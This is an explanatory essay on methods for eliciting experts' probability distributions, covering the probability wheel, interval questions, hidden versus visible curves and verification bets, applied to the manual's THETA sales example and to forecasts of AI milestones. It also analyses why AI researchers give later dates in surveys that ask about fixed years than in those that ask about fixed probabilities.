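Staël von Holstein and Matheson give a plausible reason but cite no experiment to support it. How strongly experts adjust their answers to fit a visible curve would have to be measured, and the 90% above is only a guess.

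### Numbers, marks and a mixed order

The elicitor begins the graph with the high and low values from the discussion of extreme outcomes. Then come five to ten wheel questions about values in no visible order. Each dot gets a number, and each method gets its own mark. For the invented expert, the elicitor's notes could look like this:

| Dot | Method | Question | Answer | Plotted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
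| 1 | Wheel | By the end of 2029? | 65% | 65% at the end of 2029 |
| 2 | Wheel | After 2040, or never? | 8% | 92% at the end of 2040 |
| 3 | Wheel | By the end of 2027? | 35% | 35% at the end of 2027 |
| 4 | Wheel | After 2032, or never? | 15% | 85% at the end of 2032 |
| 5 | Interval technique | Median? | End of 2028 | 50% at the end of 2028 |
| 6 | Interval technique | Lower quartile? | End of 2027 | 25% at the end of 2027 |
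| 7 | Interval technique | Upper quartile? | End of 2029 | 75% at the end of 2029 |

Asking about the dates out of order has much the same purpose as hiding the graph. If the elicitor asked about 2027, 2028 and 2029 in turn, the expert could add 15 points each time without thinking about any of the dates. Jumping from 2029 to 2040 and back to 2027 makes this harder. Switching between "by this date" and "after this date, or never" also makes this harder, although the elicitor then has to convert some of the answers.

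The extremes are an exception to the mixed order. Winkler and colleagues recommend asking about them before the middle of the distribution, so that the expert doesn't start from a central value.

Hiding the graph doesn't make the expert forget earlier answers, and some questions include them. To find the lower quartile with the interval technique, for example, the elicitor has to state the median the expert has just given. A wheel question about a new date doesn't include any earlier answer, which is another reason to use the wheel first.

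### Fifteen dots for THETA

The manual's sample interview shows how an elicitor uses the hidden graph. The marketing man is estimating yearly sales of a machine called THETA once its market has matured, and his company is deciding whether to launch it. Staël von Holstein and Matheson disguised the product and the figures. The interviewer collects fifteen dots:

| Dots | Method | Probability of sales below each value |
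|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Odds | 3,000: 90%; 500: 5% |
| 3–7 | Wheel | 1,000: plotted at 45%; 800: 20%; 1,500: over 60%; 2,500: over 90%; 400: about 5% |
| 8–10 | Interval technique | 1,200: 50%; 1,000: 25%; 1,400: 75% |
| 11–15 | Wheel | 1,000: 35% or 45%; 700: 15%; 2,000: 90%; 2,500: 95%; 500: 7–8% |

After four dots, the interviewer sees a gap between 1,000 and 3,000, so he asks about 1,500 and 2,500. In his answer for 2,500, the marketing man gives sales below 2,500 a higher probability than sales below 3,000, which is inconsistent. The interviewer doesn't mention the reversal yet. He asks one more wheel question, about 400, and moves on to the interval technique.

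The next three dots lie on a much steeper line. They put half the probability between 1,000 and 1,400 machines, while a straight line between the later wheel answers for 1,000 and 2,000 would put only about a fifth in that range. Staël von Holstein and Matheson take the steeper line as a sign of central bias. The interviewer could explain the bias to the marketing man and train him to give better answers, but he chooses to check the dots with another technique and goes back to the wheel.

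When he goes back to the wheel, though, he tells the marketing man he will use it to show what is on his graph, and sets it to 60% orange for a bet on sales above 1,000. This reveals part of the hidden graph. It also skips the two easy questions that would have let the marketing man approach his answer from both sides, so the 60% could anchor his answer.

The next answer is also doubtful. In the digitised manual, the marketing man prefers the wheel at 60% and is indifferent at 65%, although a larger orange sector makes the wheel a better bet. The second setting may have been 55%, which would put 45% of the probability below 1,000 instead of 35%. Both figures are well above the 25% implied by his lower quartile, so the methods still disagree.

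### What did the interviewer miss?

The interviewer plots the third dot at 45%, the probability of sales above 1,000, when it should be at 55%, the probability of sales below 1,000. The mistake hides a second reversal, in which sales are likelier to fall below 1,000 (55%) than below 1,200 (50%), the median from the interval technique.

The marketing man could have noticed the wrong dot if he had seen it straight away. Hiding the graph makes such errors harder to catch, because the expert is the only other person in the room who knows what the answer was. The institute's interview form offers some protection. It has separate columns for the probability of an outcome at or below a value and the probability of one above it, so the elicitor can write down the answer as given and convert it afterwards.

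The dots at the low end don't fit well either. The second odds answer puts 5% below 500 machines, and the wheel puts about 5% below 400. Taken literally, these answers leave almost no chance of sales falling between 400 and 500. The project breaks even at 500, so a wrong curve could do the most damage here. The interviewer asks about 500 again, but the reason he gives is the break-even point, not the flat stretch of the curve. The new answer of 7–8% puts two or three percentage points between 400 and 500.

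### The moment the expert sees the curve

After the fifteenth dot, the interviewer draws a smooth curve, following the later dots most closely, and shows the marketing man the graph. The interviewer explains that every dot is one of the marketing man's own answers, then brings up the reversal between 2,500 and 3,000. He says early answers about odds often overstate the chance of extreme outcomes, and he guesses that the wheel answer at 2,500 is closer to what the marketing man believes.

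The interviewer tests this guess only after giving his opinion, by offering the bet at 5% that makes the marketing man give up his earlier answer of 1 chance in 10. By then, the marketing man already knows which answer the interviewer expects. The bet would have been a better test if the interviewer had offered it first.

The interviewer's explanation doesn't work at the other end of the curve. The early odds gave the extreme outcome, sales below 500, a lower probability (5%) than the wheel did (7–8%), yet the curve still follows the wheel. In practice, he seems to use the later answer, which may be sensible but isn't the rule he explains. Both comparisons also depend on wheel settings below 10%, where the wheel is less useful according to the manual.

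The marketing man then asks to see the other experts' curves. The interviewer puts him off because he wants all five experts to think the question through alone before they meet. Finally, the marketing man asks to see his boss's curve, since the boss is the one who has to commit himself. He learns that the boss plans to rely almost entirely on the marketing man's estimate. If their curves matched at the meeting, the match would be as worthless as the agreement of an expert who has been copying from the graph.

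### When two answers clash

The numbers and marks help the elicitor find out why answers disagree. If dots 1 to 4 lie on one line and dots 5 to 8 on another, and each line includes dots from both methods, the expert has probably changed their mind during the interview. If all the wheel dots lie on one line and all the interval dots on another, the disagreement more likely comes from the methods.

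When the elicitor uses the wheel first and the interval technique second, a difference between the answers could come from the change of method or from the expert having second thoughts. Going back to the wheel helps to separate the two. If the new wheel answers match the old ones, the change of method probably caused the difference, and if they match the interval answers, the expert has probably had second thoughts. For THETA, the wrong dot makes this comparison harder to interpret at 1,000 machines, but it works at 2,500, where the wheel answers stayed above 90%.

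Staël von Holstein and Matheson advise elicitors to discourage experts from trying to stay consistent with their early answers. The questions make people think harder, and the aim is to record what the expert believes at the end. If the expert remembers an important fact halfway through, all the earlier dots may be out of date, and the expert and elicitor may need a break before they start again.

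Clashes can also arise when the expert makes an assumption for some questions but not for others. In one of the manual's examples, an expert has trouble estimating the cost of a subsystem because the vendor might go out of business. The interviewer suggests a separate estimate for each case.

The same approach works for the milestone. Suppose the invented expert gives governments a 20% chance of restricting the training of AI systems. The expert puts the probability of the milestone by the end of 2029 at 25% with restrictions and 75% without them. The overall probability is then

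0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 75% = 65%

This is the expert's wheel answer for 2029, while the interval technique implies 75%. An expert who thought about restrictions during the wheel questions and forgot them later would produce this difference. But forgetting them should also raise the probability for the end of 2027, or leave it unchanged, and the interval technique gave a lower figure for that date (25%, compared with 35% from the wheel). Forgetting the restrictions can't explain both differences, so the elicitor still has to consider a central bias.

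### Who decides which answer is right?

When the THETA interviewer finds that the wheel and the interval technique disagree, he asks five more wheel questions and no more interval questions. Ten of the fifteen dots then come from the wheel, and the curve follows the latest of them. The marketing man agrees to the result, but an interviewer who preferred the interval technique could have asked more interval questions and perhaps got him to agree to a narrower curve.

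Some evidence supports preferring the wheel. Abbas and colleagues found a slight advantage for fixed values over fixed probabilities, and Staël von Holstein and Matheson often saw quartiles that were too close together. But Murphy and Winkler's weather forecasters got their quartiles about right with the interval technique. With experts like them, an elicitor who always favored the wheel might make a good distribution worse.

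The elicitor could instead treat the two answers as imprecise measurements of one belief and average them, giving more weight to the more reliable method. For the milestone by the end of 2027, the answers are 35% and 25%. Suppose that wheel answers typically vary by 5 points and interval answers by 10. Weighting each answer by one over the square of its typical error gives the wheel four times the weight, and the average is 33%. This works well for random errors, but systematic bias remains. If the interval technique consistently makes the distribution too narrow, the average keeps a fifth of the resulting bias, and if the wheel is the biased method, it keeps four fifths. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, a technical report by Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), addresses the problem of reconciling such answers.

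Averaging the two answers also leaves out the expert, who may have a good reason for preferring one. It would be fairer to tell the expert which two answers disagree and ask for the reasons behind each, without saying where the answers came from or which one the elicitor trusts. The elicitor can do this without showing the whole graph. Staël von Holstein and Matheson themselves suggest showing experts some of their inconsistencies during a long session, mainly to keep them interested.

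The elicitor should then repeat both kinds of question and keep the original answers on file. If someone later asks why the milestone's curve has 30% of its probability in 2028 and 2029, the record should include the expert's other answer, 50%, and the reason for using the lower figure.

### Software that shows the distribution

Many elicitation tools instead let the expert watch the distribution take shape. The manual mentions an early version, used in psychological experiments where people moved two levers to change a density curve on a screen. In SHELF's roulette method, the columns of chips show the distribution, and the expert can move a chip as soon as a column looks too tall.

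In the SHELF software that Dstl describes, the expert moves dividers on a coloured bar to mark the median and quartiles. The elicitor then fits a curve, shows it to the expert and invites corrections. When there are several experts, Dstl recommends showing them a distribution again after combining their judgments.

The bar is visible throughout, but the fitted curve appears only after the expert has given all three values. Dstl's practice is therefore closer to the manual's than it first seems, because Staël von Holstein and Matheson also consider a graph useful feedback once the expert has answered the questions.

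The elicitor also has less to hide with these tools, because twenty chips of 5% each always add up to 100%, and three dividers in the right order always fit some rising curve. The expert answers each question once, so a visible display can't spoil a comparison between two methods unless the elicitor later uses a wheel to check the chips. In that case, the expert will remember how tall the columns were.

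A visible display is quick, which suits a busy expert, and it lets the expert correct a misplaced answer while the reasoning behind it is fresh. Someone who sees the milestone's curve reach 92% by 2040 may realise for the first time how little probability that leaves for "never". Visibility may also help with trust. The marketing man, who worries about how others will use his curve, might have worried less if he had watched it being made.

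A smooth curve can look right to an expert even when it misrepresents their belief. Suppose an expert believes that either current methods will reach the milestone by 2028 or it will require a new idea that won't arrive before 2032. The cumulative curve should rise, stay nearly flat for a few years and rise again. If the software fits a distribution with a single peak, such as a normal distribution, the flat stretch disappears. The expert may accept the smooth version because it looks like the graphs in textbooks. Even without software, an expert watching the dots being drawn by hand could smooth away the flat stretch.

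### A computer in place of the elicitor

The Stanford Research Institute also had a program that conducted the whole interview, and it kept the curve hidden until the questions were over. The sample session took about 25 minutes and cost around $9. In that session, Staël von Holstein reached each of the five fractiles by two routes, and the full results were:

| Cumulative probability | First route | Second route |
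|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 127 | 135 |
| 1/3 | 157 | 156 |
| 1/2 | 180 | 179 |
| 2/3 | 192 | 210 |
| 5/6 | 230 | 290 |

The close match at the median is weaker evidence than it looks. For the second route, he had to split the range from 157 to 192, both of which were his own earlier answers. He may have remembered putting the median at 180. The program displayed both sets of values at the end but left him to reconcile them.

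Staël von Holstein and Matheson have strong reservations about this kind of interview. Repeated checks avoid some of the problems of asking for numbers directly, but they find that the distributions are almost always too narrow when there is no person to balance the discussion. They recommend the program only for people who have been through several real interviews about similar quantities, and they think even long experience with the program isn't enough for a new kind of quantity. But they see a use for it when a decision is too minor to justify an interviewer's time, or when an organisation uses probabilities routinely.

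The program used only the interval technique, which they think produces narrow distributions anyway, so their experience doesn't show that the missing elicitor caused the narrow distributions. A modern program could mix wheel questions with bets on ranges, ask them in random order and withhold the graph until both sets were complete. It could also convert "above" into "below" without mistakes like the one at 1,000 machines.

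Such a program would make it easy to test the manual's advice to hide the curve. It could show the growing graph to a random half of the experts and hide it from the rest, using quantities whose true values the researchers will soon learn. If Staël von Holstein and Matheson are right, the experts who see the graph will give more consistent answers but not more accurate ones. If those experts' distributions are also more accurate, it would be better to let experts see the graph.

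## How are verification questions posed?

Once the expert's answers provide enough points, the elicitor fits a curve to them and uses the last phase of the interview to check whether the expert believes it. This check is needed because the elicitor drew the curve between the points, and it may have implications the expert never considered. To test it, Staël von Holstein and Matheson turn points on the curve into bets, show the expert the curve as a density, and ask whether the expert would bet according to it. If the expert isn't comfortable with the result, they return to the earlier questions.

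The elicitor can check whether a distribution agrees with someone's judgment only by working out what the distribution implies and asking that person about those implications.

### Two bets from one point

In one of the manual's examples, the curve for the THETA machine shows a 65% chance that sales will stay below 1,400. The elicitor sets the wheel to 65% orange and asks whether the expert would rather bet on orange or on sales below 1,400. Both bets have the same prize, so the expert should find it hard to choose if the curve is right.

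| The expert would rather bet on | Probability of sales below 1,400 | What the elicitor does |
|---|---|---|
| Either | 65% | Keeps the point |
| The wheel | Below 65% | Shrinks the orange sector until the expert is indifferent, and lowers the curve to that setting |
| Sales below 1,400 | Above 65% | Enlarges the orange sector until the expert is indifferent, and raises the curve to that setting |

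Suppose the expert prefers the wheel and becomes indifferent at 55%. The curve then has to pass through 55% at 1,400, so ten points of probability move to sales above 1,400. If the expert earlier gave sales below 1,200 a probability of 60%, the two answers contradict each other, and the elicitor has to ask about 1,200 again.

If a bet fails at one of the old dots, the expert disagrees with an earlier answer, but if it fails between dots, the elicitor may have drawn the curve badly. Software can make the second possibility easy to overlook. *Report quantiles and probabilities from the fitted probability distributions*, a help page for the SHELF software, describes a function that by default returns the same quantiles the experts gave. Those are useful for checking the fit, but the elicitor has to request other points to test the gaps. The elicitor should also test the curve where the decision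 depends on it. For THETA that is mostly between 400 and 1,000 machines, so 1,400 would be a poor choice if there were time for only one bet.

An expert who is indifferent at 65% may also be indifferent at 55% and 75%, in which case the answer confirms very little. The elicitor can check by trying those settings too. Davidson and Marschak (1958) also point out in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* that people don't always make the same choice when they face the same options again. Suppose an expert really believes in 60% and picks the wheel at 65% only seven times out of ten. A single bet then points the elicitor in the wrong direction 30% of the time, and taking the majority of three independent answers lowers this only to 22%. Staël von Holstein and Matheson sensibly want a few confirmed points before they stop, but small errors will still get through.

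### Two peaks

The shape of a distribution is hard to see on a cumulative curve. The elicitor can show the shape by dividing the range into intervals and calculating how much the curve rises across each one.

In the manual's example, an expert has estimated how many units of a tank a certain country will have in use in five years. The curve rises, levels off and rises again:

| Number of tanks | Probability | Probability per 100 tanks |
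|---|---|---|
| 400–600 | 27% | 13.5% |
| 600–1,000 | 17% | 4.25% |
| 1,000–1,200 | 31% | 15.5% |

The middle interval is twice as wide as either of the others but has the least probability. According to the expert's answers, a number near 500 or 1,100 is therefore more likely than one near 800. Staël von Holstein and Matheson draw this as a bar chart with bars of equal width, and the chart has two peaks.

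An expert who sees no reason for the flat stretch in the curve might say it looks odd, and the elicitor would then go back over the answers. Another expert might explain that the tank could work only in the desert, which would mean about 500 units, or in both the desert and the tropics, which would mean about 1,100. In that case the two peaks reflect what the expert believes, and it would be a mistake to smooth them away.

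The elicitor shouldn't accept the explanation too quickly, since people find it easy to explain something once they are told it is so. There is a simple way to test it. If the two scenarios hardly overlap, the height of the flat stretch is the probability of the desert-only scenario. Here the curve goes from 36% to 53% across the stretch, so the expert should give "desert only" a probability somewhere around 45%. An expert who says 15% has a sensible story that doesn't fit the curve. It is then better to ask for a separate curve for each scenario and combine them:

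F(v) = q × F₁(v) + (1 − q) × F₂(v)

where q is the probability of the first scenario.

An expert's explanation can also justify only part of a curve. In another of the manual's examples, an expert estimates the average time between failures of a new component. The curve gives a 17% probability to values between 105 and 110 hours and zero probability to values above 110. The expert explains that the specification requires 110 hours and that nobody has a reason to exceed it. This explains the peak, but not why 111 hours would be impossible, and on reflection the expert gives values above 110 a 5% probability.

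### What if it hasn't happened by then?

For the invented milestone, the wheel answers imply a probability of 15% a year in 2028 and 2029, about 7% a year from 2030 to 2032, and about 1% a year from 2033 to 2040. It isn't obvious whether the expert should find this decline strange. Later years would get less probability even if the milestone were equally likely to arrive in any year that began without it, because it would more often have arrived already.

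The elicitor can remove this effect by asking about each period on the assumption that the milestone hasn't arrived before it. Dividing the chance of arrival between dates a and b by the chance of no arrival by date a gives

P(arrival by b, given none by a) = (F(b) − F(a)) / (1 − F(a))

For 2033–40 this is (0.92 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85), or 47%. The periods have different lengths, so the elicitor also needs a yearly figure. If the yearly chance h is constant over a period of n years, the chance that the milestone doesn't occur in that period is (1 − h)ⁿ. Setting this equal to (1 − F(b)) / (1 − F(a)) and solving gives h.

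| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | The same, if not before | Per year, if not before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028–29 | 30% | 46% | 27% |
| 2030–32 | 20% | 57% | 25% |
| 2033–40 | 7% | 47% | 8% |

The expert may not have noticed that their forecast implies a drop of two thirds in the yearly chance after 2032. The elicitor could ask, "Imagine it's 1 January 2033 and no system has passed. Would you rather bet that one passes this year, or on the wheel at 25%?" An expert who intends the drop will prefer the wheel, even when it is set at 15%. If the expert is indifferent at 25%, and would be again every January, the chance of no arrival by the end of 2040 would be 0.15 × 0.75⁸, or about 1.5%. This contradicts the 8% the expert gave earlier, so the expert has to revise one of the answers.

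The yearly chance may reasonably drop because, if laboratories have tried and failed until 2033, current methods may not be able to reach the milestone. Any probability the expert gives to "never" also lowers the later yearly chances. If the expert gives "never" 5% and the elicitor excludes those cases by replacing the 1 in the formula with 0.95, the yearly chances become 29%, 31% and 14%. If nearly all of the 8% stood for "never", the same adjustment would remove the drop.

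The expert may instead have ignored how long the periods were. The table lists 46% for two years and 47% for eight, as would be expected from someone with the time bias that Staël von Holstein and Matheson describe.

The same calculation helps the expert choose between the two curves. The quartiles from the interval technique imply a 33% chance in 2028 and, if nothing happens that year, a 50% chance in 2029. An expert who can't say why the chance should be so much higher in 2029 has a reason to move the quartiles apart.

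### A set of questions for the milestone

Suppose the elicitor and the expert have settled on the wheel answers. A set of verification questions could look like this, with the same prize for every bet:

| One bet | The other bet | An expert who believes the curve prefers |
|---|---|---|
| A system passes by the end of 2031 | The wheel at 78% | Either |
| No system passes by the end of 2029 | The wheel at 35% | Either |
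| A system passes by the end of 2027 | No system passes by the end of 2029 | Either |
| No system passes by the end of 2040 | An orange ball from an urn with 8 orange balls in 100 | Either |
| A system passes by the end of 2029 | The wheel at 80% | The wheel |
| A system passes in 2030, 2031 or 2032 | The wheel at 10% | The milestone |
| A system passes by the end of 2040 (bets off if one passes before 2033) | The wheel at 47% (bets off in the same case) | Either |

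The 78% for 2031 comes from the straight line the elicitor drew between two dots, so a question about it tests that line. The bet against arrival by the end of 2029 tests the complement of an earlier answer. Renooij recommends preparing questions about both an event and its complement because this helps suppress overestimation.

An urn replaces the wheel for 2040 because 8% would be a narrow sector on the wheel. Suppose the expert prefers to bet against arrival by the end of 2040 when 8 of the urn's 100 balls are orange, and becomes indifferent only when 15 are. That implies an 85% probability of arrival by the end of 2040, but the curve already reaches 85% at the end of 2032. The expert would have to rule out arrival from 2033 through 2040 or lower the figure for 2032.

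The elicitor deliberately sets the wheel away from the curve, at 80% and at 10%. An expert who also says "either" to these bets has only a vague opinion or is agreeing with everything.

The last bet presents the formula for arrival after a given date as a choice between betting on the wheel and betting on the milestone. Both bets are called off if the milestone arrives by date a. The wheel bet otherwise wins with probability w, so its overall chance of paying is w × (1 − F(a)). The milestone bet pays if the milestone arrives after a but no later than b, which has probability F(b) − F(a). The two chances are equal when w is the probability of arrival by b given no arrival by a.

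### Milestones that can't come in the wrong order

An elicitor who asks about several milestones can compare their curves. Take an easier version of the invented milestone with the same panel and the same tasks, but with 50% success instead of 80%. A system that passes the harder test also passes the easier one, so on every date

F₅₀(t) ≥ F₈₀(t)

If the expert gives the harder milestone a 65% chance of being reached by the end of 2029 and the easier one 60%, at least one answer is wrong. The expert's median date for the easier milestone also can't be later than the one for the harder milestone.

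This works only when the order follows from the definitions. Nearly everyone would expect AI to manage one-week tasks before one-month tasks, but the panel might pick unusually hard one-week tasks or test the longer ones first. If an expert reverses the order, the elicitor can ask why but can't call it an error.

People break the logical rule that a more demanding event can't be the more likely one when that event makes the better story. Renooij describes an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who was concerned with social justice as a student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. The mistake tended to disappear when people were asked how many out of 100 people like Linda fitted each description. An elicitor could similarly ask, "Out of 100 ways the next few years could go,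 in how many does a system pass by the end of 2029?" It's best to ask about the two milestones some time apart, because an expert who hears both at once will put them in order without thinking about either.

Two answers can also be in the right order and still imply something odd. If the expert gives the easier milestone an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 and the harder one 65%, the answers imply a 65/80, or 81%, chance that the harder one has arrived by then if the easier one has. The expert evidently expects the harder milestone to follow the easier one quickly, and the elicitor can ask whether that's so.

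Renooij describes a related check by the psychologist Ward Edwards, who showed his expert the distributions for one variable under different conditions and asked whether they differed as expected. When keeping these relationships in mind, the expert also gave much the same answers if asked again. For the milestone, the elicitor could show the expert, side by side, the curves with and without government restrictions on training.

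### Would the expert bet by the curve?

Staël von Holstein and Matheson end by asking whether the expert would be willing to bet according to the plotted curve. In the manual's more detailed procedure, they ask whether the expert would base decisions on it. An expert can easily say yes to this question, particularly when the meeting is about to end.

In a more demanding version, the elicitor would ask the expert to imagine that a well-informed colleague will pick one side of each matched bet, leaving the expert with the other. An expert who believes the curve should have no preference between the two sides. One who says "as long as I don't get 2027" has identified a point on the curve to revise.

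The elicitor should ask the expert to choose between bets, not to say what they would pay for one. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Slovic and Lichtenstein had people choose between a bet with a better chance of winning and one with a larger prize, and later name a price for each. People who chose the bet with the better chance often put a higher price on the other one. An expert may therefore believe the curve even if their prices contradict it.

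### How much does agreement prove?

Verification questions come at the end of the interview, when the expert is tired and wants to be helpful. Renooij advises against sessions longer than an hour, but the manual's interviews can last 90 minutes. The elicitor could leave some of the bets for another day, which would also give the expert time to forget the earlier numbers.

The wording of a verification question can make it easier to agree than to disagree. In the manual's dialogue about manufacturing cost, the interviewer explains at length why half the probability must lie between the expert's quartiles, then asks whether this agrees with the expert's judgment. The expert says, "Yes, I think so." To say no, the expert would have had to disagree with the interviewer and, apparently, dispute arithmetic. Experts can more easily answer honestly when they are asked to choose between "inside" and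 "outside" the quartiles.

Bets don't remove the problem, because an expert may call two bets "about the same" to be polite. In an illustrative dialogue in an appendix to the manual, the interviewer reads a 70% chance of sales below 1,200 from what appears to be the same THETA curve that gave a 65% chance of sales below 1,400. They can't both be right, since a cumulative curve never falls, but the expert accepts the 70% anyway. A real expert could do the same, and the elicitor would record the wrong number as confirmed.

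An expert who has already seen the curve can read answers to the bets off it, so it seems better to offer the bets first and discuss the curve's shape afterwards. Staël von Holstein and Matheson discuss the shape first and then offer the bets.

It would help to know how often experts revise at this stage, but the marketing man's change of mind about 3,000 machines is a single case, and McNamee and Celona give no count for their reversed questions. A low revision rate would also be hard to interpret, since it could mean that the curves were good or that the experts were polite. The bets with a deliberately wrong setting could distinguish these explanations. If experts reject most of these bets but few of the others, their agreement is some evidence that the curves are good.

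### Coherent answers can still be badly calibrated

Renooij distinguishes three things to verify: whether the probabilities obey the laws of probability, whether the expert would give the same ones again, and whether they match how often the events happen. Bets derived from the curve can help check the first two. An expert can pass every test in this section and still be far too sure of an early date, so the tests don't establish the third.

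Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues worked with the Australian Department of Defence on a forecast of losses for an aircraft that its forces had never flown (*Improving expert forecasts in reliability*). Alongside the 17 questions of interest, the experts answered 15 whose answers the researchers could check. On those 15, the average expert's 90% intervals contained the truth only 36% of the time.

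The researchers asked for a lowest and a highest plausible value and for the expert's confidence in that range, then converted each range to a 90% interval. Experts could correct the result if it didn't reflect what they believed, which is a kind of verification. They also discussed their first estimates with each other before giving second ones, which improved calibration. The discussion could supply facts and arguments that an expert lacked, whereas a bet read from the expert's own curve adds nothing to what the expert has already said.

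Correcting an expert's curve directly from a record of their past forecasts can cause problems. Staël von Holstein and Matheson plot how often events happened against the probability the expert had given them, and in their typical example, events given a 20% probability happened about 35% of the time. If the elicitor replaced every 20% with 35%, every 80% would have to become 65%, or the probabilities of an event and its complement would no longer add up to 100%. The typical plot is also above zero at a stated probability of zero, so a corrected curve would give the milestone some chance of having arrived before the interview.

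They prefer to train the expert with feedback on questions that have known answers, partly because experts object when an interviewer or a boss changes their numbers. They think the subject of the questions doesn't matter, and suggest the legal whiskey production of the United States in 1970 as an example. It is less clear that such practice would improve a forecast for 2033, but an expert whose intervals have just missed the true answer on six questions out of ten at least has a reason to look at the milestone's curve again.

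## Why do AI researchers give later dates when asked about fixed years?

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, compared the two methods in an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for three fixed years, which is the fixed-value method. The other half gave the number of years until a milestone reached three fixed probabilities, which is the fixed-fractile method. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which describes the survey's design, calls these the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings.

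Respondents got one of the two framings at random, so a large difference between the halves must come from the questions, not the people. Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and they may not be typical of the field. But they decided to take part before they knew their framing, so any bias from who took part should affect both halves alike. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, each respondent kept one framing throughout, to reduce confusion. So, unlike the invented expert, nobody gave two curves for the same milestone.

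The respondents had no elicitor. They typed numbers into text fields without using a probability wheel, discussing extreme outcomes or seeing the resulting curve. AI Impacts did test the questions beforehand on people who said aloud what they thought each question meant.

### Twice as far away

The survey's best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Counting from October 2023, the 50% point for HLMI was 34 years away (2057) when researchers were asked about fixed years and 17 years away (2040) when they were asked about fixed probabilities.

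Both figures come from curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the raw answers. The half asked about fixed probabilities gave median answers of 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. The half asked about fixed years gave median probabilities of 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40.

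Straight lines between the medians make it possible to read each set of answers in both directions:

| | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 10 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 40 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | More than 40 |
| Chance within 10 years | 23% (from the line) | 10% |
| Chance within 20 years | 50% | 30% |
| Chance within 40 years | 77% (from the line) | 50% |

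The 10% and 50% points are both exactly twice as far away with fixed years as with fixed probabilities. The probabilities on the two curves differ by 13 percentage points at 10 years, 20 at 20 years and 27 at 40 years.

A few extreme answers can't explain the gap, because they barely affect medians and the gap also appears among confident and sceptical respondents. In the fixed-probabilities half, the most confident 15% expected HLMI to reach a 50% chance within 7 years, while the most confident 15% of the fixed-years half gave it at least a 50% chance within 10 years. The most sceptical 15% of the fixed-probabilities half thought it would take at least 20 years for HLMI to reach a 10% chance. With fixed years, the most sceptical 15% gave it a chance of 10% or less even within 40 years.

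The gap is larger for some jobs. Adamczewski found that the median respondent asked about fixed years gave a 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. About 85% of the respondents asked about fixed probabilities put the 50% point at 2043 or earlier.

### The same direction each time

Grace and colleagues found in their 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys that researchers gave later dates when asked about fixed years. In the 2023 survey, the two framings gave dates for HLMI that were 17 years apart, while the combined date moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047. The change between surveys still seems to be real. It was statistically significant among respondents given fixed probabilities, and even the later of the two 2023 dates was 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the combined forecast in 2022.

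AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, reports a 50% date of 2042 for HLMI, 18 years after the survey, but doesn't give separate dates for the two framings. If the framings still differed by a factor of two, with 18 years between them, they would give roughly 13 and 25 years, or 2037 and 2050. These dates are only illustrative, because the gap may have grown or shrunk.

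*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) used both framings to ask whether AI systems will have experiences of their own. In one set of questions, AI researchers and members of the public guessed what each group believed. Under both framings, AI researchers thought the public expected such systems sooner than other AI researchers did. With a fixed date, their average guess was 53% for the public and 44% for AI researchers. With a fixed probability, their median guess was 2040 for the public and about 2050 for AI researchers. Members of the public thought the reverse, also under both framings. These guesses about each group's beliefs can't show how the framing shifts a person's own forecast.

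So a survey may be a better guide to who expects a milestone sooner, or whether expectations have moved, than to the date itself.

The same answers also cluster on round numbers. Three of the four median guesses for a fixed date were exactly 50%, and the median years were 2035, 2040, 2050 and about 2050. Rounding 43% to 50% is a small change, but rounding 2043 to 2050 adds seven years. But it isn't obvious why rounding alone would favour later dates under one framing.

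### What could cause the gap?

Fixing the values mainly changed the width of people's distributions in the experiments with almanac questions, but in the AI surveys it moves the whole curve later. Whether the survey fixes years or probabilities, the 50% point for HLMI is four times as far away as the 10% point, so the lower half of the curve has the same proportions.

A tendency to spread probability evenly over the options shown does not explain the later dates. The three years for HLMI create four periods: the first 10 years, the next 10, the 20 after that, and everything later, including "never". Equal shares would give cumulative probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%, close to the 23%, 50% and 77% on the line through the fixed-probabilities medians. People with those beliefs who moved towards equal shares would hardly change their answers, and wouldn't arrive at the fixed-years answers of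 10%, 30% and 50%. If the fixed-years half did move towards equal shares, they expected HLMI even later than they reported, and the gap would have been larger without this effect.

People might also avoid high probabilities, which could hold down the answer for 40 years but can't explain why they gave 10% for the first 10 years instead of 23%. Respondents didn't avoid high numbers in general, either. For the job of retail salesperson, the median answer for 2073 was 90%, and more than a quarter of respondents said 100%. The median chance given for machines being able to do every job within 10 years was 0%. If respondents had avoided extreme answers, as Fujii and colleagues saw students do when giving odds, that figure would have been higher.

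The years on the form could act as anchors. Suppose that people think of a milestone as belonging somewhere near the years they see. The survey usually offered 10, 20 and 50 years, so this would push a near milestone later, as happened with retail salespeople. It should also pull a distant milestone closer. Full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, is a suitable test because respondents with fixed probabilities put its 50% point 70 years away, beyond every year on the form:

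| | Median answers for FAOL |
|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70 years, 90% in 100 years |
| Fixed years | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 years |

The fixed-years answers are later here too. They reach 10% at 50 years, when the line through the other medians is already at 23%. Anchoring on the offered years may contribute to the gap for near milestones, but for FAOL some other effect must push in the opposite direction.

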